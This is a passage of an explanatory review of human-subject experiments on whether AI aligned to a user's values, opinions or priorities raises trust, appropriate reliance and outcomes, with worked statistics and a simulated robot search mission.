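# How much evidence human-subject studies give that aligning AI to its users helps them

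## What is claimed about alignment and what would count as evidence

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people want them to. Some of this work aims to align AI with society as a whole, and some with the individual user. In the second kind, a robot might learn whether its teammate cares more about speed or safety, or a chatbot might adapt its answers to a user's tastes. Work on this personal alignment assumes that people will trust an AI more if it shares their values, priorities or preferences, and that such an AI will serve them better. Researchers seldom argue for these claims, but experiments with human participants can test them. Those experiments do not test whether alignment prevents large-scale harm from advanced AI.

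Much technical work assumes that aligning AI to its users helps them, without testing whether it does. Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, call the benefit of alignment the "one implicit assumption" behind the algorithms in their field. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, write that this benefit "has not been empirically verified". Both teams were introducing their own experiments, and researchers have a motive to call their question neglected, so an independent count of the studies that test the claim would be useful.

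Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 much-cited papers on value alignment, found by following citations of four influential works on training AI from human feedback. About four in five of the papers (79%) did not explain what they meant by values, and slightly more (82%) used people's preferences in their place. Only 29 gave the number of people who had rated the AI's answers, and some papers used simulated humans in place of real ones. The count of 29 is rough, since two readers of the same paper agreed about the size of the rater pool only 64% of the time. Smart and colleagues also did not record how many papers measured what users gained. Their review shows that the field pays little attention to the people it means to serve, which makes the complaint of Bhat and colleagues believable but does not quite prove it.

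### What can be aligned

"Alignment" can mean at least six different kinds of match between a person and a machine, and a finding about one kind may not apply to another.

The broadest kind of alignment is a match between the AI's values and the user's. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) defines values as desirable ends or ways of acting that guide a person across situations. Goals are what the person pursues in a particular task, and preferences are rankings among the options at hand. The paper gives an example of an assistant that follows its user's past decisions but misses the values behind them. The assistant is answering email while the user is away, and a student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The assistant refuses because the user has refused such requests before, for the sake of consistency. The user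 would have granted this one, because care for the student mattered more here than consistency.

People can also share every goal with a machine and differ in the weights they put on them. In the simulated mission that Bhat and colleagues use, a person and a robot search a town for gunmen and want to avoid both injury and delay. Each judges an action by the same formula:

reward = −(*w* × harm to health) − ((1 − *w*) × time lost)

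Only the weight *w* differs between people. Suppose, as in the simulation, that an injury and the delay from sending in an armoured robot first each carry a penalty of 10 points. A person with *w* = 0.9 will want to send the armoured robot first once the chance of a threat passes 11%. For a person with *w* = 0.6, the threshold is 67%. Alignment here means that the robot adopts the person's weight.

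An advisor can also share a person's decision but not their reasons, or their reasons but not their decision. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who must choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation, and who ranks kindness above achievement. An advisor might recommend the party because going shows care. It might instead recommend the party because going is good for one's reputation, a reason this person ranks lower. Or it might recommend staying home because a friendship lasts longer if nobody overextends themselves, which appeals to kindness but leads to the opposite decision. An experiment that varied only decisions could not show whether people also care about an advisor's reasons. When 121 participants picked an advisor to consult on such dilemmas, they chose the one that shared only their reasons 40% of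 the time, the one that shared both 31%, and the one that shared only their decision 29%.

Designers can also align an AI to a person's confidence by fitting the AI's report of how sure it is to how sure the person is. The last candidate is response preferences, meaning which of two answers a person likes better. Developers collect many such comparisons and train language models on them. A preference for short answers, for example, reveals little about what someone values.

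### From a match to a benefit

For an AI that gives advice, the usual claim is really a chain of five:

1. The AI is aligned with the user in some specified respect.
2. The user perceives the match.
3. The user comes to trust the AI more.
4. The user relies on it differently.
5. The user ends up better off.

Trust here means a person's willingness to be vulnerable to the AI's actions or advice, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of following the AI's advice. The outcome is what the person ends up with, such as a correct decision, a finished task or later wellbeing.

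A woman who uses a budgeting assistant would rather clear her debts than travel, and the assistant ranks the two the same way. This alignment could still fail to help her at any of four later steps. She may not recognize it, because the assistant's breezy messages make her think it is meant to encourage spending. She may recognize it but distrust the assistant because it got a sum wrong last month. She may trust the assistant but ignore its advice to cancel a holiday because her sister has already booked the flights. Or she may follow all its advice, repay a loan early and incur a penalty that the assistant overlooked. In each case, a researcher who stopped measuring one step before the failure would have reported a success.

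Studies have found gaps between the alignment designers build and the alignment users perceive, so the two need separate measurements. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) reports on a system that inferred people's values and showed them the result. Its estimates correlated moderately with their questionnaire answers (about 0.58, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one). But participants judged the match by its degree, style and justification as much as by whether the content was correct. Hegemann and colleagues built a 13-item questionnaire to measure perceived alignment, and they report that earlier user studies relied on unvalidated, home-made scales.

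Trust in AI is also only loosely related to reliance on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's scores on a trust scale correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, so trust scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Low trust can even accompany heavy reliance. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI shallow, prone to invention and weak at mathematics, but still relied on it heavily.

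### Relying on the right advice

More reliance is good for the user only if the advice is good. Researchers therefore speak of appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The informative cases are those where the person decides first, the AI then disagrees, and one of them is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible results:

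| Person's first decision | AI's advice | Final decision | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |

Many authors call the last row under-reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesizes that high trust leads people to accept wrong advice and low trust leads them to reject correct advice. If so, an AI that gains trust by resembling its user would lead the user to reject less correct advice but accept more wrong advice.

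*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) contains an example of that trade-off, although the experimenters varied how the AI's advice was displayed, not the AI's alignment. The AI was right in 75% of cases. People followed correct advice 67.8% of the time and overruled wrong advice 43.8% of the time with one interface, compared with 77.4% and 35.4% with another. The second interface made people more compliant but no better at telling good advice from bad. Their share of correct decisions still rose, from about 62% to 67%, because the AI was usually right. If the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time and these rates had stayed the same, the share would have fallen.

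Studies of alignment also need to separate the influence of an AI's advice from prior agreement, because an AI built to resemble its user will agree with the user before it gives any advice. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) gave people decision aids that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. Some erred on questions that most people get wrong, others on questions that most people get right. People's final decisions agreed with the human-like aid 84% of the time and with its opposite 58% of the time, but 74% and 43% of their decisions had already agreed before they saw the advice. After seeing the advice, people switched to the aid's answer in 11% of decisions with the human-like aid and 15% with the other, so a study that measured only final agreement would have wrongly concluded that the human-like aid had more influence.

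*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and concludes that trust and confidence ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. It adds that users can express high trust in a system that aligns with them without any objective sign of that trust.

### Being aligned and being useful

A great deal of published evidence addresses only whether training makes a model match people's preferences. In the typical test, raters compare answers from a model trained on someone's preferences with answers from an ordinary model, and they prefer the trained model's answers. This is evidence that the training worked, but it doesn't show that anyone who acted on those answers fared better, because nobody followed up with the raters. To show a benefit, researchers have to give some users the aligned system and others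 an otherwise identical version, then measure what happens to both groups.

The raters are often language models. *PRISM-X* (2026) notes a growing body of work in which language models simulate the participants, and in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) two language models act out users with assigned tastes. This is risky because real users may not notice an improvement that only simulated users have confirmed. Zhang, Liu and August (2026) found in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* that human judges rated personalised answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while language-model judges widely rated them better. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four language models tried to predict which parts of a personalised research tool's output its real users had disliked, and did no better than a rule that always guesses the most common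 answer.

### How an experiment tests a link

If people chose their own assistants, those who were already trusting might choose ones that resemble them, and the resemblance would then seem to cause the trust. Assigning the versions at random removes this problem, because the groups then differ systematically only in what the experimenters varied.

In a between-subjects design, each person meets one version. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, for example, divided 596 people among 18 decision aids. In a within-subjects design, each person meets every version. Comparing each person's responses with their own removes the effect of some people rating everything highly, but seeing one version can affect how people respond to the next. Bhat and Shi had every participant complete three missions with three kinds of robot, and rotated the order with a Latin square, so that each robot came first, second and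 third equally often.

An effect size measures how large a difference is. The most common one, *d*, divides the difference between two conditions' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If trust scores have a standard deviation of 20 and average 60 with an aligned AI and 50 with the other, *d* is 0.5. If the scores are also bell-shaped, a random person from the aligned group would outscore a random person from the other group about 64 times in 100. At *d* = 0.2 it would be about 56 times, compared with 50 if there were no difference. For within-subjects designs, researchers often report *dz*, which divides the average change within a person by the standard deviation of those changes. If the changes in this example had a standard deviation of 16, *dz* would be about 0.6. Because the same ten-point difference can give different values of *d* and *dz*, a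 *d* from one study is not comparable with a *dz* from another.

Any sample gives an estimate, and a confidence interval shows how imprecise it is. If a study were repeated many times, about 95 of every 100 of its 95% intervals would contain the true value. Park and colleagues found that people chose the advisor that shared only their reasons more often than the one that shared only their decision, by 10.1 percentage points, with an interval from 3.9 to 16.2. The whole interval lies above zero, so researchers call the result statistically significant. The gap between the fully aligned advisor and the decision-only one was 1.9 points, with an interval from −3.7 to 7.2. That interval is consistent with a modest preference in either direction, so the result does not show that people were indifferent, although readers often take "no significant difference" to mean that.

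Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A study with low power will often miss a real benefit or harm. Based on a pilot, Park and colleagues expected an effect size (*dz*) of about 0.3, calculated that they needed roughly 75 to 100 people for 80% power, and recruited 121.

A manipulation check tests whether participants noticed the difference that the experimenters meant to create. Without one, a null result could mean either that alignment does not matter or that participants did not notice it. Checking the materials is a weaker safeguard. Park and colleagues had 42 annotators read the advisors' replies without knowing the intended labels, and required them to identify the intended decision and value at least 85% of the time. This shows that the replies were clear, but not that each participant felt that an advisor shared their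 values.

External validity is whether a result holds for other people, tasks, systems and settings. Bhat and Shi's participants were all students at one university, and they chose between two actions in a computer-generated town. Bhat and Shi suggest that their findings should extend to a rehabilitation robot that balances a patient's pain against long-term health. That may be true, but only further studies could establish it.

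### Reasons to expect a benefit

Among people, shared values and trust go together, which gives the claim some support. In *The Value of Value Congruence*, Edwards and Cable (2009) surveyed employees of four organisations to learn why those whose values match their employer's tend to be more satisfied and keener to stay. Of the four explanations they tested (better communication, predictability, liking and trust), trust explained the most. In the theory presented in *Interpersonal trust*, trust depends on how similar the other party seems. Both papers fit the early steps of the claim, but neither establishes the final step, since satisfaction and a wish to stay are attitudes. A survey also cannot rule out that contented employees come to see their employer's values as their own.

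A second argument comes from teamwork. Bhat and colleagues cite evidence that machines which adapt to people can improve performance, and that passengers trust self-driving cars more if the cars keep adjusting to each passenger's preferred driving style. A machine can adapt to someone without always deferring to them, however. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which a robot could override its partner's preferences. Teams did better when the robot adapted to how cooperative the person was than when it simply obeyed.

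The argument from delegation seems to me the strongest of the three.

Economists who study agency, in which one person delegates a task to another, hold that shared goals matter most when the person delegating cannot fully monitor the agent. Park and colleagues apply this idea to AI. Users can reject a recommendation after reading it, but they depend on the assistant's goals when it sends messages unsupervised. Participants in their study were wary of handing over that much control. They declined all three advisors in 12% of choices about consulting one and in 38% of choices about letting one act for them, even though one of the three matched both their values and their decisions.

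### Reasons to doubt it

Agreement is pleasant and can make people careless. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion scrutinised its reasoning less. Users would then fail to check an AI when it makes the same mistakes they do, which is when checking is most useful.

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, turn the worry into a model. When people feel confident, they follow their own judgment. When they feel unsure, they follow the AI with probability *r*, and *r* falls as the AI contradicts them more often in the cases where they felt confident. If it contradicts them in a share *D* of those cases, then *r* = 1 − *D*, and their error rate in the unsure cases is

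*r* × (AI's error rate) + (1 − *r*) × (person's own error rate)

Suppose the person errs in 40% of unsure cases and the AI in 20%. With *D* at 50%, the person ends up wrong in 30% of them. If the AI contradicts the person less, so that *D* drops to 10%, that falls to 22%, and alignment has helped by increasing trust. But if training the AI to imitate the person also raises its own error rate in the unsure cases to 35%, the person ends up wrong in 35.5% of them, which is worse than with the AI they trusted less. Amin and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a single model generally cannot be best at both jobs. They tested the idea on simulations and on recorded human accuracy and confidence, but took the link between agreement and reliance from earlier studies.

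Another argument is that a second opinion adds no information if it is wrong in all the same places as the first. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that when an AI's errors are opposite to a person's, the person can use strategies that guarantee better expected results.

These doubts are about an AI that matches its user's judgments, whereas the argument from delegation is about one that matches the user's goals. A financial adviser can want exactly what the client wants and still know things the client does not. Experiments that make an AI agree with its user's answers therefore provide little evidence about an AI that shares the user's goals, and vice versa.

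For judgments, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues observed both effects in the same experiment. People rated human-like aids as more useful and more accurate than equally accurate aids with opposite errors. They changed their minds 43% of the time when a human-like aid contradicted them, and 26% of the time when an aid with opposite errors did. In an exploratory analysis, however, the aids that erred differently from people raised the accuracy of their decisions slightly more.

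## Was alignment really varied? Experiments on shared values and trust

To learn whether alignment builds trust, researchers have to change how closely an AI matches its users and see whether trust changes too. Some studies use a weaker method, asking people how similar an AI seems to them and how much they trust it, and find that the two answers are correlated. But something else could explain both answers. For example, a man whose navigation app has just found him a quick way home may say that the app thinks like him and that he trusts it. Both answers would come from the quick journey, and rebuilding the app around his values might change neither. Even a study that sets out to vary alignment can end up only showing that people's opinions of an AI are correlated.

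### Five agents and a hostage

Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, tried to vary how closely an AI agent's values matched those of each participant. The 89 participants first completed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which they rated how much they resembled each of the people described. The answers give a score for each of ten values, such as security, benevolence and achievement. The researchers then used each participant's ranking of the values to build five agents. The closest agent promoted the participant's two highest-ranked values, the next promoted the third and fourth, and so on down to the bottom two.

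Participants then imagined that they had to enter a building and rescue a hostage. The agents advised them one at a time in a chat window, in random order. Every agent reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, so all five seemed equally well informed. The rest of the advice expressed the agent's pair of values. An agent built around security and self-direction, for example, let participants choose their equipment but told them to hand the kidnapper to the police. After each agent's advice, participants filled in one questionnaire on how similar its values were to theirs and another on how much they trusted it.

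The manipulation check failed because participants rated the second- and third-closest agents as more similar to themselves than the closest agent.

Mehrotra and colleagues suspect the scenario is the cause. The questionnaire measures what people care about in general, and self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) often ranked highest. Neither has much to do with rescuing a hostage. Security and stimulation suit that task better, and the second agent promoted those values for many of the participants who felt closer to it. Participants may also have read different values into the advice than the researchers intended, since the researchers needed three rounds of rewriting to settle the wording.

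After the failed check, the researchers ignored the five categories and analysed only the similarity ratings. Comparing trust across the five agents would still have been an experiment, and it would have shown designers whether building an agent from someone's values questionnaire makes that person trust it more, even if they don't notice the match.

### Two opinions from one person

The remaining result was a Kendall correlation of 0.46 between two questionnaires, one measuring similarity and the other trust. Roughly, for two ratings picked at random, the one with the higher similarity score also has the higher trust score 73% of the time, ignoring ties. A straight-line fit gave an *r*² of 0.308, so similarity ratings accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust ratings.

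Such a link can arise even if shared values don't affect trust. Some people rate everything highly. Someone who finds an agent's advice sensible may rate that agent highly on every question, which psychologists call the halo effect. Or trust might come first, if people assume that an agent they trust must share their values.

A little arithmetic shows how much the first two habits could explain. Suppose each rating is the sum of two parts:

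similarity rating = *S* + *G*

trust rating = *T* + *G*

Suppose the similarity rating is *S* + *G* and the trust rating is *T* + *G*, where *S* is how similar the agent seems, *T* is how far the person trusts it, and *G* is a general leaning for or against the agent. Suppose also that the three are uncorrelated and that *S* and *T* have equal variance. The correlation between the two ratings then equals the share of each rating's variance that comes from *G*. An *r*² of 0.308 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.555, so *G* could account for the whole result if it supplied about 55% of the variance. A smaller *G* would account for part of it, and we cannot tell from the two questionnaires alone how large *G* was.

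Comparing each participant's ratings of different agents would remove the influence of people who rate everything generously, but not the halo effect, because the same participant can find one agent's advice sensible and another's silly.

The participants also chose an agent to take into the building, and more than 72% picked the one they had rated highest on similarity and trust. Choosing an agent is closer to relying on it than rating it is, but a general preference for one agent could explain the choice just as well. Of the 55 people who gave reasons for their choice, 42% mentioned shared values and 23% mentioned balanced advice.

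Mehrotra and colleagues concede that the correlation might come from people judging the suggestions consistently. They still conclude that people will trust an agent more if its values resemble their own, and later papers have repeated this causal claim. For example, *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) cites the hostage study as finding that value similarity "positively affects" trust.

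### Counting 89 people as 436

The 89 participants rated five agents each, for up to 445 ratings. Mehrotra and colleagues report 436 observations when they correlate similarity with benevolence and willingness, two components of their trust scale. The usual formulas assume that each observation comes from a different person. But a participant who distrusts all machines will give five low scores, and the last four add little information to the first.

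The cost of ignoring this depends on how alike one person's ratings are. For a straight-line fit, the true variance of the estimated slope exceeds the reported variance by a factor of about

1 + (*m* − 1) × *a* × *b*

Here *m* is the number of ratings per person, *a* is the correlation among one person's similarity ratings, and *b* is the correlation among the parts of that person's trust ratings that similarity does not predict. If *a* and *b* were both 0.5, the factor would be about 2, and the 436 ratings would carry as much information as 221 independent ones. If both were 1, the ratings would carry as much information as 89 independent ones.

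Here the mistake affects the precision of the result more than its direction. With 436 independent ratings, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.555 would run from 0.49 to 0.62. With 89, it would run from 0.39 to 0.68, which is still far from zero. But a weaker correlation, such as 0.15, would be statistically significant with 436 independent ratings and not with 89.

Researchers can correct for repeated ratings with a mixed-effects model, which gives each participant a separate baseline. That would not remove the halo effect, which is the more serious problem for the hostage study.

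### Leaving the match to chance

Random assignment deals with both generous markers and halos. Eder and colleagues used it in an experiment with 1,000 people. They first measured each participant's opinion on a topic, such as whether space exploration is a worthwhile investment. The participant then discussed the topic for three to five minutes with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for or against, and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert.

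The assistant's side was assigned at random, so whether it agreed with a participant was also random. Each side matched some participants' views and opposed others', which separates the effect of agreement from the appeal of one side's arguments.

Participants rated assistants that shared their opinion as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. This is much better causal evidence than the hostage study provides, but it concerns opinions rather than values. Two people who both value knowledge can disagree about spending money on rockets, and an assistant that takes one side in a debate reveals little about its other priorities. The participants also had no decision to make that could turn out well or badly.

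Matching personalities had little or no effect, and introverts rated the introverted assistant as less trustworthy and competent. In contrast, *People Affiliate more with AI that Resemble to Themselves*, the researchers' summary of three experiments with the older model GPT-4, reports that extroverts felt closer to a chatbot that used extroverted language. In the last experiment, people felt closer to a chatbot that mirrored their whole personality profile than to one with exactly the opposite profile.

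The two sets of results may differ because feeling connected to a chatbot is not the same as trusting it. The mirror experiment also has a weakness that random assignment does not fix. Most people describe themselves as more friendly and conscientious than not, so a chatbot with the opposite traits would usually be rude and careless. Participants may have preferred the mirroring chatbot because it was friendly and careful, rather than because it resembled them. Researchers could rule this out by giving each participant a chatbot that mirrors some other participant.

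A similar difficulty arises when an AI resembles its user in several ways at once. In *Trusting a Virtual Driver That Looks, Acts, and Thinks Like You*, Verberne, Ham and Midden put 111 people in a driving simulator with a virtual driver that either resembled them or did not. People trusted the similar driver more, both before and after experiencing its driving. Because that driver also looked and acted like them, the experiment cannot show that shared goals or values alone would have raised trust.

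Verberne and colleagues also report that perceived similarity mediated the effect on trust before the drive. The driver built to be similar did seem more similar to people, and those who saw more similarity trusted it more. The first finding shows that the manipulation worked. The second is again a correlation between two opinions held by the same person, because the researchers did not assign perceptions at random.

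### Telling people that an AI shares their values

Researchers can also vary alignment by changing what they tell participants about it. Li and Xu (2025) report two experiments in *Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction*, a Chinese-language preprint on ChinaXiv, but only the second experiment varied alignment.

In the first experiment, 145 young adults read statements on social issues from two agents, one with conservative values and one with open values. The agents were AIs for 73 participants and people for the rest. Participants judged which agent's views were closer to their own. They then said how willing they would be to seek each agent's advice, and whose advice they would take, in imagined dilemmas about finance, health care and human resources.

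Li and Xu scored the difference between each person's answers for the two agents, which cancels out any tendency to rate both generously. But participants determined which agent counted as similar, so the experiment measured perceived alignment and did not vary it. Answers to the three dilemmas were also only loosely consistent (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.50, where 1 is perfect consistency).

In the second experiment, 116 people completed a values questionnaire and then saw two radar charts, web-shaped diagrams with one spoke for each value. Each chart laid the participant's own profile over an agent's. One agent's profile was close to the participant's and the other's was not, so here the researchers did set the degree of match. They asked participants afterwards which agent was more similar, and excluded 4 of the original 120 for contradicting themselves or picking the wrong chart. Nearly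 everyone had noticed the difference. Excluding the people who failed this check guarantees that everyone left had passed it, but this matters little with only four exclusions.

The effects were large. Among participants who dealt with AIs, *d* was 0.79 for seeking advice and 0.85 for taking it in the first experiment, and 0.92 and 1.63 in the second. These are *dz* values, calculated from differences within each person, so they are not comparable with a *d* from an experiment on two separate groups, such as the virtual-driver study.

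The procedure also favoured large effects. Participants knew only which agent's values were closer to their own. They had seen no sample of the advice and no record of how it had turned out, and when the researchers asked whose advice they would take, they could not answer "neither". Many probably guessed what the study was about. People with no other information will use shared values to choose an advisor, but these experiments cannot show how much shared values still matter once people know how good the advice is.

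Li and Xu also divided the questions in the second experiment into matters of fact and matters of value, and found no significant overall difference between them. People apparently leaned towards the like-minded agent even on factual questions, although sharing someone's values does not make an AI better informed. On questions of value, similarity had a weaker effect when the agents were AIs than when they were people. The evidence for this difference was clear for taking advice (*p* = 0.006) and borderline for seeking it (*p* = 0.053). Li and Xu think that questions of value remind participants that an AI has no real values.

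Li and Xu knew of only one earlier published study of shared values between people and machines, by Yokoi and Nakayachi (2021), although there were at least two more. Yokoi and Nakayachi examined transport and medical care, and contrasted utilitarian values, which favour whatever action does the most good overall, with deontological values, which put duties and rules first. Participants can grasp that contrast more easily than a profile of ten values. But a utilitarian machine and a rule-following one will often choose differently in the same emergency, so a person who trusts one more may be responding to its values or just to its decision.

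### Showing values through advice

In ordinary use, people have to infer an AI's values from what it recommends. Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, reproduced this with dilemmas about allocating kidneys. They randomly assigned participants to conditions such as no AI, an AI with similar ethical values, and an AI with dissimilar ones.

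The dissimilar AI had a larger overall effect on people's decisions, but when people disagreed with the AI, they changed their minds more often if it was the similar one.

These two findings are compatible, because a dissimilar AI disagrees with people more often. Suppose a similar AI contradicts people in 10 dilemmas out of 100 and changes their decision in 4, while a dissimilar AI contradicts them in 50 and changes their decision in 10. The similar AI is more persuasive per disagreement (40% versus 20%), but the dissimilar AI changes more decisions overall. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues observed the same pattern with decision aids whose mistakes were either like or unlike those people make, so it does not seem limited to ethical decisions.

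The higher rate of persuasion could occur even if people trust the similar AI no more than the other one. An AI that shares someone's values will mostly contradict them on close calls, where people are easier to persuade. An AI with different values will also contradict them in cases where they feel strongly. To separate this explanation from trust, researchers would have to compare how people respond to the same advice on the same dilemmas from both AIs.

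Narayanan and colleagues also report that the effect came from the values expressed in the AI's recommendations, not from participants perceiving the AI as similar to themselves. We would expect this if the explanation from close calls is right. Whatever the cause, this means an AI can influence its user without the user recognising that their values match, and a study that measured only perceived alignment would miss this influence. The experiment cannot show whether the influence was good for anyone, since people disagree about which patient should get a kidney.

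### Sharing the decision or sharing the reasons

An AI with different values usually recommends different decisions too, so Park and colleagues varied the two separately. They used two language models to search 200 everyday dilemmas for those that set two opposed values against each other, such as benevolence and achievement. Eighteen qualified, and the experiment used eight. For each dilemma, a language model wrote four replies, justifying each of the two possible decisions once with each value.

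The 121 participants completed a values questionnaire, and the value each person scored higher on, of the two studied, determined which replies counted as aligned. Participants then read three of the four replies side by side, from advisors identified only by colour, and picked the advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision. Each advisor kept the same role throughout, matching the person's decision, their reasons or both.

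"Their decision" here means the option that a participant's questionnaire scores favoured. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the participant might have chosen differently. For example, someone can rank kindness above achievement and still skip a friend's party to prepare for work. The separate annotators who checked the replies could not test for this mismatch.

The reasons-only advisor got 40% of picks, against 31% for the fully aligned one and 29% for the decision-only one. A preference for shared reasons over shared decisions could explain that lead, but vote splitting could explain it about as well. Two of the three advisors recommended the same option, so people who wanted to hear that option defended could pick either of them, while those who wanted the other option had only one advisor to pick.

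If participants had ignored the reasons and had chosen, 60% of the time, the option their values favoured, their choices would have split 30–30–40, which is almost exactly what happened.

The fairest test of reasons compares the two advisors that recommended the same option for different reasons, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. A fourth advisor, with the opposite decision and reasons, would have allowed a second such test, but participants never saw its reply. The two advisors that recommended the option favoured by participants' values received 60% of the picks, compared with the 67% expected by chance, so participants leaned somewhat towards the dissenting advisor. Park and colleagues suggest that people may like to hear an alternative that their own values can support. This preference was stronger in dilemmas that set concern for others against personal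 success, so it may depend on which values are at stake.

In the last part of the study, participants considered using the same advisors for new tasks, without seeing what the advisors would recommend. The tasks included apologising to someone, answering a hostile public comment, allocating a donation and screening job candidates. This time participants could refuse all three advisors. Refusals rose from 12% when an advisor would be consulted to 27% when it would draft a message for review and 38% when it would act.

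Consulting and acting involved the same six situations, so the 26-point rise from consulting to acting (interval 19.8 to 32.2) reflects the greater control participants would have handed over. The drafting tasks used different situations, so the middle figure is harder to interpret.

Among participants who accepted an advisor, preferences shifted by 12.9 points (interval 5.0 to 20.6) from the one that shared only their reasons towards the one that shared both. Even so, no advisor had a statistically significant lead in the new tasks. The shift may have occurred because people care more about an AI's decisions when it will be making them, or because participants could no longer see the replies. The study cannot separate these explanations.

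An exploratory analysis sorted participants by how strongly they favoured one value over its opposite. The third with the strongest preferences refused to consult any advisor 17% of the time and refused a draft 41% of the time, compared with 5% and 16% for the third with the weakest. Participants with the strongest preferences had the most reason to care whether an advisor shared their values, but they were the least willing to use the advisors, even though a matched one was available.

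The refusals do not show whether alignment makes people more willing to delegate. Every participant was offered the same three kinds of advisor, so there was no comparison group without an aligned advisor. The tasks were also hypothetical, so the percentages measure only what people said they would allow.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Did the check pass? | What they measured | Result |
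|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrotra and colleagues | Which of a person's values the agent promoted | No | Ratings of similarity and trust | Correlation of 0.46 between the two ratings |
| Eder and colleagues | The AI's opinion and personality, at random | Tested on the AI's own output | Ratings of trust, competence, warmth and persuasiveness | Higher with a shared opinion; little or no effect of personality |
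| Verberne and colleagues | A virtual driver's overall similarity | Yes | Trust before and after the drive | Higher for the similar driver both times |
| Li and Xu, first experiment | AI or human agents; participants judged similarity themselves | Does not apply | Willingness to seek and take advice | Effects of 0.79 and 0.85 for AIs |
| Li and Xu, second experiment | Match between value profiles on a chart | Yes, for at least 116 of 120 people | Willingness to seek and take advice | Effects of 0.92 and 1.63 for AIs |
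| Narayanan and colleagues | Ethical values behind an AI's advice | Perceived similarity did not explain the effect | Changes in kidney decisions | Dissimilar AI had more effect overall; similar AI won more disagreements |
| Park and colleagues | Match in decision, reasons or both | Tested on separate annotators | Hypothetical choice of advisor | 40% picked shared reasons only; refusals rose from 12% to 38% |

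## Did performance rise along with trust? Robots that learn a user's priorities

None of the experiments on shared values measured whether participants ended up better off. The second check on an alignment study is therefore whether it recorded, alongside trust scores, an outcome that researchers can measure without asking anyone's opinion. If trust rises but that outcome doesn't improve, people may simply like the aligned AI better.

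Bhat and Shi measured both trust and performance in a simulated search for gunmen, comparing robots that adopt a person's priorities with robots that keep their own.

### The search mission

Each participant, a student at the University of Michigan, played a soldier searching 40 sites in a town. At each site a drone reported the chance that a gunman was inside. A recommendation system, which the paper also calls a robot, then advised the participant either to go straight in or to send an armoured robot first. Sending the armoured robot took about 15 seconds, and a participant who met a gunman without it lost 5 points of health. The participant made the final choice, saw what happened, and moved a slider to show how much they trusted the advice.

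Everyone completed three missions, each with a different source of advice:

- The fixed robot had its own weights for health and time, and treated the participant as having the same ones.
- The learning-only robot estimated the participant's weights and used them to predict how the participant would react, but it still based its advice on its own weights.
- The adaptive robot estimated the participant's weights and based its advice on them.

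The learning-only robot makes this a better design than a simple comparison of aligned and unaligned robots, because it helps show whether a benefit came from predicting the person well or from acting on the person's priorities.

### How the robot infers someone's priorities

In the reward formula for this game, a person multiplies harm to health by a weight *w* and lost time by 1 − *w*, so the robot has only one number to learn. It cannot observe *w* directly. It can observe whether the person follows its advice, and it interprets that behaviour with a simple model:

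chance of following the advice = *t* + (1 − *t*) × *q*

chance of rejecting it = (1 − *t*) × (1 − *q*)

Here *t* is the person's trust, from 0 to 1, and *q* is the chance that they would choose the recommended action if they were deciding alone. The model assumes that people usually prefer the action with the higher expected reward, but not always:

*q* = exp(*κ* × reward of the recommended action) / [exp(*κ* × reward of the recommended action) + exp(*κ* × reward of the other action)]

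The number *κ* describes how consistently someone picks the better action. At *κ* = 0 they choose at random.

Suppose the robot is considering only two possible health weights, 0.3 and 0.8, and thinks them equally likely. Trust is 0.5. The robot advises the person to go in unprotected, and the person sends the armoured robot instead. Suppose that someone with a weight of 0.3 would choose the armoured robot 30% of the time when deciding alone, and someone with a weight of 0.8 would choose it 80% of the time. Since a person with trust of 0.5 decides alone only half the time, the chances of a rejection are 0.15 and 0.40. The robot multiplies each chance by its earlier belief, then divides by the total so that the new beliefs add up to 1:

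| Health weight | Belief before | Chance of rejection | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.73 |

The robot uses the average of its beliefs as its estimate of *w*, so the estimate rises from 0.55 to about 0.66. In the experiments, the robot spread its beliefs over the whole range of possible weights and repeated the calculation after every site.

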